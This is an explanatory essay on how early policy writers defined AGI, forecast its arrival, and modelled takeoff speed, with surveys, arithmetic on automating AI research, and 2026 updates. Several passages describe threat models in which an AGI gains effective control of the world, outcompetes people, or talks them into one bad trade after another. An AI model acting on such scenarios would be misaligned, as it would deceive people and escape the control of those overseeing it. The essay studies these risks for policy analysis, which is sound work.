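# How policy analysts weigh the risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence

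## What is AGI, and who first treated it as a policy question?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Narrow AI does only one kind of task well, like a chess program that can beat the world champion but cannot read a contract. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI. If they succeed, AGI will affect employment, military power and scientific research, and many writers think it may also threaten human survival, so it has become a matter for governments. A small number of lawyers, philosophers, economists and institute researchers did the early work on AGI as a public policy question between 1997 and 2018, without an AGI to study.

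Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that matched an average adult at every mental task would be generally intelligent but far from superintelligent. Much of the early argument depends on how long the step from one to the other (the "takeoff") might take.

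Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The older phrase, "friendly AI", described a broader goal. John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, cites a definition from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on which a friendly AI would seek to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". McGinnis, a law professor, suggests a weaker test, that the AI should not harm people or limit their freedom, whether out of malevolence or stupidity. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, writes of systems that may fail to be "fully aligned with human values". That standard also differs from doing what users intend, since an AI that faithfully served a dictator would do what its user intended, but hardly anyone would call it aligned with human values.

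Catastrophic risks also differ from existential risks in scale. A catastrophic risk threatens serious damage to human well-being worldwide, and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) sets the threshold at ten million deaths. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Sotala and Yampolskiy's wording covers only extinction, while Dafoe adds any "other permanent loss in value", which might include a permanent tyranny. Ten million people are a little over 0.1 percent of those now alive, and extinction would kill about eight hundred times as many, not counting people not yet born.

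### How the definitions differed

The term AGI comes from Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. It is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build goods molecule by molecule and could also copy themselves. Gubrud gave one section to AI because he thought that information technology might lead to the same military dilemmas even if assemblers never worked. By AGI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. Such a system need not copy the brain or be conscious, but it has to be able to do work such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

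Gubrud included military operations in that definition because he held that people, more than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Engineers get tired, go home, make mistakes, and resist being forced into senseless wars. An AI that could replace them would remove that limit, whether or not it could also write poetry.

Sotala and Yampolskiy credit Gubrud with the term but leave factories and battles out of their definition. Their AGI performs at or above the human level "in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones", understands natural language robustly and can solve problems in general. They add two cautions that later writers often forgot. The line they draw between narrow AI and AGI is a simplification for the paper and may be less clear in reality. They also distinguish AGI from "human-level AI" because "general" does not mean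 "human-like".

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, 2018) uses nearly the same definition and bases it on a theory of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This makes generality a matter of degree, since driving a car is a more general task than chess. It also ties intelligence to control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Accepting the definition therefore gives a reader some reason to worry about AGI.

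By August 2017, the terms were no longer clearly distinct. That month the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with emerging technologies, gathered 22 people in San Francisco to discuss AGI and policy. Allison Duettmann (2017) records in the meeting's report, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that the organisers proposed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as the starting definition of AGI. Some participants objected that the two should not be conflated. Others wanted to count the whole of civilisation, people and machines together, as a superintelligence, and one suggestion was that corporations were the first generation of AIs. Another objection was that human thinking is a poor model of generality because evolution has left it with biases and hardware limits. The disagreement affected estimates of when AGI would arrive, which began at zero years because AGI already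 existed under some definitions.

People still confuse AGI with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a recent article from a US military press, uses the two terms interchangeably and describes a scenario in which two such systems destroy advanced civilisation within hours. That would require superintelligence, which the ordinary definition of AGI does not include.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This replaces earlier references to brains, novelty and knowledge with autonomy and a comparison with paid labour, which an economist could at least begin to measure. Some later definitions rely even more on economic measures. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires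 economic growth of 10 percent a year. These measure what happens after a system arrives, and they can mislead, since a very profitable narrow system might pass while a general system under tight regulation might fail.

Dafoe avoided the problem by using the term "advanced AI" instead, meaning systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they are general. The term makes sense for planning research, because a system with superhuman skill in persuasion or cyber-operations could upset world politics without being general. It is less useful to legislators, who must specify which systems a law covers.

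### Why the choice matters to policy

Suppose a company builds a system that follows instructions and is better at keeping accounts, answering customers, reviewing contracts, writing software and most other paid occupations than the people who now do them. Under the OpenAI Charter, this is AGI. It is not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it may be only slightly better than a good employee. A government would immediately face questions about what happens to wages, to the taxes on them, and to people whose training has lost its market value. These questions arise whatever one believes about machine motives. METR describes the effect on pay and employment as contested, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology and what regulators allow.

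The argument that AGI could threaten human survival needs more premises than the argument that it could cause job loss. The system must act against the intentions of the people who run it, or somebody must use it for destructive ends, and it must be powerful enough that others cannot stop it. Policies for job loss, such as retraining or a new tax, would not reduce this danger, and safety tests for dangerous behaviour would not help people who lose their jobs. Gubrud would have seen a third problem, since a fully automated factory can also make weapons.

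Sotala and Yampolskiy mention competition for jobs as one of the challenges AGI could pose, then turn to AGIs that act in ways their creators did not intend. Automation is also part of this second argument. As AGIs do more of the work, people leave more of the decisions to them, until replacing the machines becomes very hard even if they are no longer subservient. The automation of work may therefore come first and lead to a threat to human survival. A government that assigns the two issues to separate ministries could miss the connection.

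### The early texts, 1997 to 2018

People worried about intelligent machines long before 1997. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, John Burden and colleagues (2023) judge that most thought about human-level AI before 2000 was extremely speculative, and they quote Alan Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Gubrud has a good claim to be the first to treat AGI, under that name, as a problem for security policy, but hardly anyone noticed. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, a popular account, researchers who believed they had coined the term learned of his paper only around 2005.

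The main texts, in order, are these:

- 1997: Gubrud's poster and draft paper for a nanotechnology conference warned of an automated arms race.
- 2000: Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, a magazine essay in *Wired*, proposed giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous, intelligent robots among them.
- 2004: Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book by a judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to possible disasters and touched on AI.
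- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an academic volume, warned against assuming too early that one understands AI.
- 2010: McGinnis's law review essay favoured government support for friendly AI over prohibition or heavy regulation.
- 2012: Ben Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal article, explored a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers that would delay or prevent far more powerful AI.
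- 2013 and 2015: Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, first a report and then a journal article, mapped other people's proposals for dealing with catastrophic AGI risk.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book, examined how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and what dangers would follow.
- 2016 to 2018: Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a policy paper in successive versions, set out what a good policy would have to achieve.
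- 2017: Duettmann's white paper reported on the Foresight workshop.
- 2018: Dafoe's research agenda listed the open questions of a new field, AI governance.

These early writers were not all responding to one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, observes that Posner seems to have known none of the earlier writers on the subject except the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and had apparently not come across even Joy's essay. It is also unclear how much Posner belongs on the list. MIRI credits him with discussing AGI "at some length". Edward Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, writes that he quickly set super-intelligent machines aside as a threat that would first require decades of scientific advances, and turned to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The two accounts are compatible, because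 Posner wrote vivid passages about robots but did not include AI among the four risks he examined in detail.

How far readers can rely on these works' claims also depends on what kind of text each one is. McGinnis argues a case, as law review essays do, and says he is not trying to prove that general AI will succeed, only that the prospect is "quite plausible". Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and invite sceptics to read the paper as an intellectual exercise. Duettmann's report records what people said at a meeting whose main purpose was not to reach consensus. Dafoe concentrates on extreme risks but cautions that he does not necessarily think them highly probable. Citing these works as forecasts of disaster would therefore misrepresent several of them.

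Any end date for this early period is a little arbitrary, but by 2018 AGI policy was no longer the concern of only a few scattered individuals. In February, the journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published Anand Ramamoorthy and Roman Yampolskiy's *Beyond MAD?*, on the race for AGI. In April, the month of the OpenAI Charter, the company's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified before a US House subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he chose to discuss ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. In May, Everitt and colleagues found that the literature on AGI safety had grown significantly since Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and they included a section on public policy. Dafoe's agenda followed in August, although he still described scholarly attention to the AI revolution as negligible.

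Changes in the technology are another reason to stop there. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues could still write that existing AI systems solved "only narrow sets of tasks". Within a few years, language models were writing essays and computer code, and people could check their arguments about general AI against real systems. The early authors wrote before such systems existed, which makes their work unusually easy to test in hindsight.

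The security establishment has since returned to Gubrud's question. In September 2025 the research organisation RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage had attended the Foresight workshop eight years earlier.

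## When did they expect AGI to arrive?

The early policy writers took most of their dates from other people. Sotala and Yampolskiy open their survey by reporting that many researchers expect AGI within 20 to 100 years, and they cite eight works for that range without defending it. The article appeared at the end of 2014, so the range runs from 2034 to 2114. Their case for preparing does not require a precise date, because it relies on the economic incentive to automate more and more work, which exists whether AGI takes 20 years or 100.

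McGinnis thinks strong AI depends on three premises: that a computer can in principle think as a brain does, that hardware becomes powerful enough to mimic human thought, and that programmers can write the software. He gives a date only for the hardware. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. If that pace continued, McGinnis wrote in 2010, hardware would match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, an estimate he took from Kurzweil. At a slower pace, it would still do so by the middle of the century. McGinnis expects computers to become a million times more powerful in thirty years, which requires twenty doublings, one every eighteen months. Doubling every two years instead would give only fifteen doublings, making computers about 33,000 times more powerful.

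McGinnis gives no date for the software, but he thinks it is progressing alongside hardware. He notes that programs had beaten the best chess players since 1997 and that cars had driven themselves through city traffic. According to Everitt and colleagues, Kurzweil extrapolated technology trends to the point where a computer could emulate a human brain, and so predicted AGI around 2029. An emulated brain would include its own software, so on this route AGI would arrive at roughly the same time as the necessary hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers examined the same route more cautiously and predicted only that AGI would arrive this century.

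### What the surveys asked

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. To avoid terms that might put some respondents off, the survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

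The median of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey depends heavily on who answered. The AGI conference-goers were the largest group, with 72 replies, and their median was 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh (2017) pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and suspected that experts outside the AGI community would be more cautious. His own survey, which used almost the same question, gave medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Müller and Bostrom also left the answer "never" out of their averages. Seven people chose it for the 50 percent mark and 28 for the 90 percent mark, so the published dates are a little earlier than they would be if those answers had been counted.

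Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a more uniform group, the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 and got 352 replies in May and June 2016. They defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 percent chance within 45 years (by 2061).

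The same paper contains good reasons not to rely on the 2061 date. Some respondents answered a logically similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues' respondents also gave roughly the same date as Walsh's AI experts had given for an easier target, although, as Grace and colleagues note, a stricter definition should produce later dates. Many people probably answered from a general feeling that AGI was some decades away, and gave the exact definition less weight than they should have.

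### The Foresight workshop

By August 2017 some researchers were shortening their estimates of when AGI would arrive, which is why the Foresight Institute held its meeting on AGI and policy. Katja Grace and John Salvatier took part, along with staff from Google Brain, OpenAI and several institutes concerned with AI risk. Duettmann reports estimates from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of 0 came from people who already counted civilisation as a whole, or some primitive existing system, as AGI.

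Participants gave considerable weight to AGI taking more than 25 years. Many also put significant probability on less than 25 years, and the group did not dismiss 5 to 10. They thought AGI might well begin as a "seed", a simple system that improves itself by rewriting its own code, and that a seed might take only 10 to 25 years because it could start out with limited abilities. The white paper gives no percentages, and "considerable" might mean 40 percent or 80, so nobody can score the workshop's forecasts as they could a survey's.

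It does record why some people had changed their minds. Many researchers had thought AGI combined the difficulties of quantum gravity, where physicists lack some crucial insight, and of building a living cell from scratch, which is far beyond current technology. By 2017 they gave more credence to a comparison with quantum computers, which engineers might succeed in building within several decades by refining existing techniques. Much of the progress since then has come from scaling up known methods, which fits that comparison rather well.

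### Why they distrusted their own dates

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 may have to wait until then, and has no series of similar cases to practise on. The workshop suggested forecasting earlier events that would make AGI more likely, and checking those forecasts.

In a small field, people also count the same opinion more than once. If a respected researcher mentions 2035 and five colleagues adopt the date, a newcomer may mistake one opinion for six independent ones. The workshop was vulnerable to this problem because many participants worked at a few closely connected institutes.

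The record of past predictions is not encouraging either. Duettmann's paper cites a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala to warn that the authority of expert surveys can mislead. Müller and Bostrom cite later work by the same pair and a colleague on how inaccurate AI predictions often are, and add that such predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away when he published it in 2005, and Müller and Bostrom's own 2040 was 27 years away in 2013. One exception was a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41 percent of those voting thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years off, and another 41 percent said "never".

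The workshop's remaining objection was that the date depends on what people do. Funding, safety research, political events and agreements between developers can all hasten or delay AGI. A government that treats 2040 as a fixed date may decide that it can do nothing. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so their figures do not cover the possibility that a war, or perhaps a treaty, halts the research.

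The workshop therefore concluded that safety work should be useful across a broad range of dates, and that at the margin people should shift effort towards work that matters if AGI comes soon. The reasoning is that if AGI is forty years away, others will have time to do whatever this generation leaves undone, but if it is eight years away, only work that starts now will count. Extra effort on the early case can therefore make sense even for someone who thinks it less likely. Better computer security is an easy choice under this rule because it would be useful in either case. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate is a harder choice because it would come too late if AGI arrived in eight. The rule doesn't help when the early and late cases call for opposite measures, as with proposals to speed AGI up or delay it.

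The philosopher Toby Ord defended a similar position in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. His median date for what he calls transformative AI is 2038, but he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI he means systems that are capable of taking over the world and that make science and technology advance twice as fast. He thinks governments still give too little weight to early dates, but he rejects the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would have different people specialise in preparing for different dates, which is more practical than requiring every measure to suit every date.

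### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts hardly changed for a few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which machine learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered Grace's survey in 2016 changed their forecast from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

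Then the predicted dates quickly moved earlier. The date in Grace's survey moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 round, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for the first general AI system fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. AI Impacts, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against quoting a median alone. The surveyed experts gave full automation a 20 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, a 55-year range that a single date does not show.

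Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several short-range forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize on each, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Experts had disagreed widely about this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025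 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance of it happening by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Forecasts for AGI itself have not converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median for AGI as 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Lee contrasts the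 panel's forecast with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which in October 2026 predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so no one will be able to say for certain whether it was right.

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, which was the group's single most likely year, though its medians were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75 percent. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to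 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

They were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR described the 80 percent as a guess, and would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The group relied heavily on this one estimate, but less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive model had given an acceleration of this size less than a 4 percent chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists many sceptics as well as other people who shortened their timelines that month, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Much of this movement was a response to the same METR report, so counting each revision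 as independent confirmation would be the double counting that worried the Foresight workshop.

### The early dates in December 2026

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. The best systems of December 2026 come close to meeting the ordinary one, which is human-level performance across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They already perform at that level in mathematics and much of programming, but they are less dependable elsewhere. Ord told Wiblin that he expects at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation with a frontier model. Müller and Bostrom's definition is easier to apply because it depends on whether machines can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Machines cannot do this yet, and many professions involve physical work that language models do not do.

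By that standard, the 10 percent date of 2022 passed without the event, as was likely. The 50 percent date of 2040 is still a reasonable guess, later than some current forecasts and earlier than others. Several forecasts from Grace's respondents now look too late. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models were doing so years earlier. Their forecasts for their own profession look especially late. The median time until machines could do the job of an AI researcher was 80 years among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. Lifland and colleagues now expect it next year. Even if it happens two decades later than they expect, the European median will have been about half a century too late.

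McGinnis was wise to predict only when hardware would match the human brain. His window opened in 2025. Whether a computer now equals a brain depends on how one estimates the brain's capacity, but neither answer would settle whether AGI exists. The range Sotala and Yampolskiy reported begins in 2034, so AGI could still arrive before then. Kurzweil's predicted date, 2029, is three years away. The most extreme of the workshop's serious estimates, 5 to 10 years, runs until August 2027.

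## What did they assume about how AGI would be built and how fast it would improve?

People who expect AGI in 2035 can still disagree about nearly every policy for it because they have different assumptions about how it will be built and how fast it will improve. Someone who expects a small, hidden project to produce a program that surpasses its makers within days has reason to want the safety problem solved before anyone starts, and to doubt that a treaty could help. If a few large companies instead improve their products publicly over many years, there may be time to correct mistakes along the way. The early writers made both kinds of assumption, often without much argument, and there are now real systems to compare them with.

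### How fast is a hard takeoff?

Sotala and Yampolskiy take three scenarios from earlier work by Bugaj and Goertzel. In a capped scenario, something prevents every AGI from exceeding a set level, roughly that of a human. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to remain involved. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less.

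Bugaj and Goertzel had reserved the term "hard takeoff" for one lasting months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended it to takeoffs lasting a few years, because even that might leave society too little time to react. At the Foresight workshop, Duettmann reports, it meant weeks, days or even hours after the last human intervention. So a writer who says a hard takeoff is likely may mean one lasting anywhere from hours to a few years. A legislature could pass a law during a three-year takeoff, but not during one that lasted a weekend.

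Gradual policies make more sense if takeoff is soft, because engineers could improve the ethics of their machines case by case, without first completing a theory of human values, and courts and markets could adapt. A hard takeoff would require solving safety in advance. Yudkowsky recommended planning for the hard case because it leaves the least time to prepare and correct errors. But that approach could miss dangers specific to a soft takeoff, which Sotala and Yampolskiy point out. Many AGIs would be at work throughout the economy, and competition might favour the ones least constrained by respect for human values. A takeoff could also be soft for ten years, make everyone complacent, and then turn hard after a breakthrough in hardware.

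The capped scenario depends on someone imposing a cap, which nobody has done. The moratorium on superintelligence that Toby Ord proposed to Wiblin would be an attempt to impose one. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, treat speed as partly a design choice. They recommend that developers keep the early stages of self-improvement slow and involve people closely, though a developer who fears losing a race may not follow that advice.

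### Three routes to a hard takeoff

A hardware overhang is a stock of cheap computing power that already exists when someone writes the software for AGI. The owner could then run thousands or millions of copies at once, perhaps at many times the speed of human thought. Sotala and Yampolskiy had some reason to think such a stock was building up. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^14 operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to 10^17 (Bostrom), and in November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached about 10^16. The units are not strictly comparable, but that machine had the capacity of a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one by Bostrom's. Just after the early period, the engineer Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, saw substantial reason to think that affordable hardware was already enough for superintelligent work.

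Developers have not left much computing power idle. They found that larger training runs gave better models, so hardware and software advanced together. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investment, which they would hardly need if they had a large surplus. Ord allows for a period in which AI is better than people at many things but there is too little computing power to run many copies. An overhang could still appear suddenly if somebody worked out how to run the same systems on a fraction of the hardware, because every existing data centre would then have far more capacity than its owners had planned for.

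In a speed explosion, an AGI designs faster chips, runs on them, and so designs the next generation sooner. If the first generation takes two years to design and each one doubles the AGI's speed, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total stays under four years however many generations follow. If each generation also takes a year to manufacture, and faster thinking does not shorten that year, ten generations take about fourteen years.

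Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a rapid speed explosion requires automating much of hardware manufacturing, and suggest that industry may have done this by the time AGI arrives. That now looks optimistic, because only a handful of companies make the crucial chipmaking equipment, and even an AGI that thought very fast would depend on their factories.

In an intelligence explosion, an AGI works out how to make a more intelligent AGI, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. McGinnis writes that it is "generally conceded" that machines with general human abilities would soon surpass people, because the processes that produced them could rapidly improve them. Many people disputed this, and he gives little argument of his own for it.

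Yudkowsky argued that evolution raised human intelligence without much changing its own method, and that people cannot edit the algorithms in their own brains. A mind that could edit itself, however, might get better at making improvements, so each round would help the next. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that this requires powerful improvements left to find. They also report an objection from J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, who thought an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources on improving itself alone. Hall was mainly objecting to the idea of a single machine doing everything itself, since he still expected a community of trading AGIs to surpass people.

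### The arithmetic of the human bottleneck

Before any intelligence explosion, people and machines would develop AI together. Suppose that people do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest instantly. A project that once took 100 days now takes 100*h* days, so it runs at 1/*h* times its original speed. Reducing the human share from 100 percent to 50 percent doubles the speed, while reducing it from 50 percent to 1 percent multiplies the speed by fifty, from 2 to 100 times the original.

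For that second step, Sotala and Yampolskiy give the figure "ninety-nine times faster". They don't show how they derived it, though a footnote compares the relationship to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how far one can speed up a task when part of it stays slow. The figure should be 50, because they say that halving human involvement at most doubles the speed, so a fiftyfold cut, from 50 percent to 1 percent, gives at most a fiftyfold gain. They may have used the ratio of machine work to human work, which rises 99-fold, from 1 to 1 at 50 percent to 99 to 1 at 1 percent. Or they may have measured from the project's original speed, since a project running at 100 times that speed is, strictly speaking, 99 times faster than it was.

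Their warning does not depend on the difference. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, which may reassure people, but most of the acceleration comes as the last few percent of the work are automated.

A more serious problem is the assumption that only human work takes time. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which take as long as the computers need. The table adds 10 days of experiments to the 100 days of human work, on the assumption that automation cannot shorten the experiments.

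| Human share of the original work | Speed with no experiments | Speed with 10 days of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |

When the experiments are included, reducing the human part from 50 percent to 1 percent shortens the project from 60 days to 11, making it about 5.5 times as fast instead of 50 times. Even fully automating the human part would make the project at most 11 times as fast as it was originally.

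METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone had raised the speed to about 1.8 times the original, for which the simple formula gives a human share of about 56 percent. METR's range for the overall rate, 1.3 to 3 times the old one, gives human shares from about 80 percent down to a little under 40. The estimate was rough, but it puts Anthropic somewhere near the halfway stage, where the speed-up is still modest and easy to misread.

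Whether the human share keeps falling depends on what kind of work is left. Ord told Wiblin that if AI progress is mostly hill climbing (making small changes to existing designs and keeping whatever works), current models may manage it and growth could be explosive. If progress needs rare new ideas, such as connectionism (the approach behind neural networks), current models have yet to show that they can produce them. He finds it credible that AI improving AI could set off an intelligence explosion, but thinks it probably won't. He was speaking in July 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, a much greater feat than the mathematics he was discussing. But people had posed that problem, and he doubts that AI can choose the interesting questions or invent new theories.

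Ord also points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. The human part of the work may therefore become slower as it shrinks, an effect the formula doesn't include. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

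### The sceptics

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several people who doubted that AGI would go far beyond human intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. This is a fair objection to endless growth, but an intelligence explosion could stop at ten times human ability and still leave people far behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead reply that AGIs would not have to be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous, because they could copy themselves quickly and might coordinate better than people do. This concedes a good deal to McDermott, since the argument now relies on the number of AGIs rather than their intelligence, and that number depends on the hardware available.

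The physicist David Deutsch argued that superintelligent AGI will never exist. In his view, people can already, in principle, work out anything that any reasoner could, and computers can at most help them test their theories faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that speed is enough, because an AGI that thought only twice as fast as any person could beat that person at any intellectual task with a deadline, including social tasks. Their argument is stronger. A person with enough paper and several lifetimes could do the same calculations as a computer, but the computer's speed would still be an advantage. Deutsch also suggested that people's ability to deal with change will grow along with the pace of technology. This argument is more convincing for a takeoff that lasts ten years than for one that lasts ten days.

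The economist Robin Hanson is an unusual sceptic because he expects growth to be very fast. He suggested that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but he saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. If AGIs respected the law, people could keep their property and live on it, much as retired people do now. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of working horses in Britain, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because the wage that would have kept them employed no longer covered their feed. The comparison is weak because Hanson's argument relies on people owning a great deal, and horses owned nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy also make a better argument, that much more intelligent AGIs could talk people into one bad trade after another without violating their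 property rights.

The economy of 2026 is nowhere near doubling in months. Ord told Wiblin why it might lag even after a superintelligence is built. He compares such a system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field but could not yet run Apple. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job, although copies could shorten this by pooling their experience. AI could therefore have a hard takeoff inside a data centre while the economy changed gradually. Hanson's scenario would then begin late, and a government watching only growth and employment figures would learn about the takeoff after it had happened.

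### One self-improving program or many services

People who feared a hard takeoff often had in mind the self-rewriting "seed" program that the Foresight workshop discussed. Duettmann explains that if AGI begins this way, tests of separate skills such as language would measure progress poorly, because a seed might do badly on them at first and then learn fast. A narrow AI built to score well on the tests would look more advanced than the seed. If so, governments should expect very little warning.

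Drexler thought that self-improvement did not need such a program. He began with a premise that most believers in AGI accept, that AI can gradually automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI can gradually automate it too. These tasks include inventing training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything, so separate systems can do them. Each released system can be fixed software that learns nothing on its own, while the process that develops new systems keeps improving. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. The process might produce a general agent but would not need one.

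Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace of AI progress, and complained that waiting for a self-improving agent had made people complacent. A government that accepted his account would track how much of AI research is automated, which he considered a leading indicator of acceleration, and would spend less effort looking for a single dangerous program.

Drexler was less convincing about incentives. He thought nobody would have much reason to build an agent that transforms itself, because services could provide the same value more safely. But someone who wants money and doesn't care how a system earns it would pay well for one that pursues it with little supervision, even if the rest of the economy gains nothing. Drexler himself accepted that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world.

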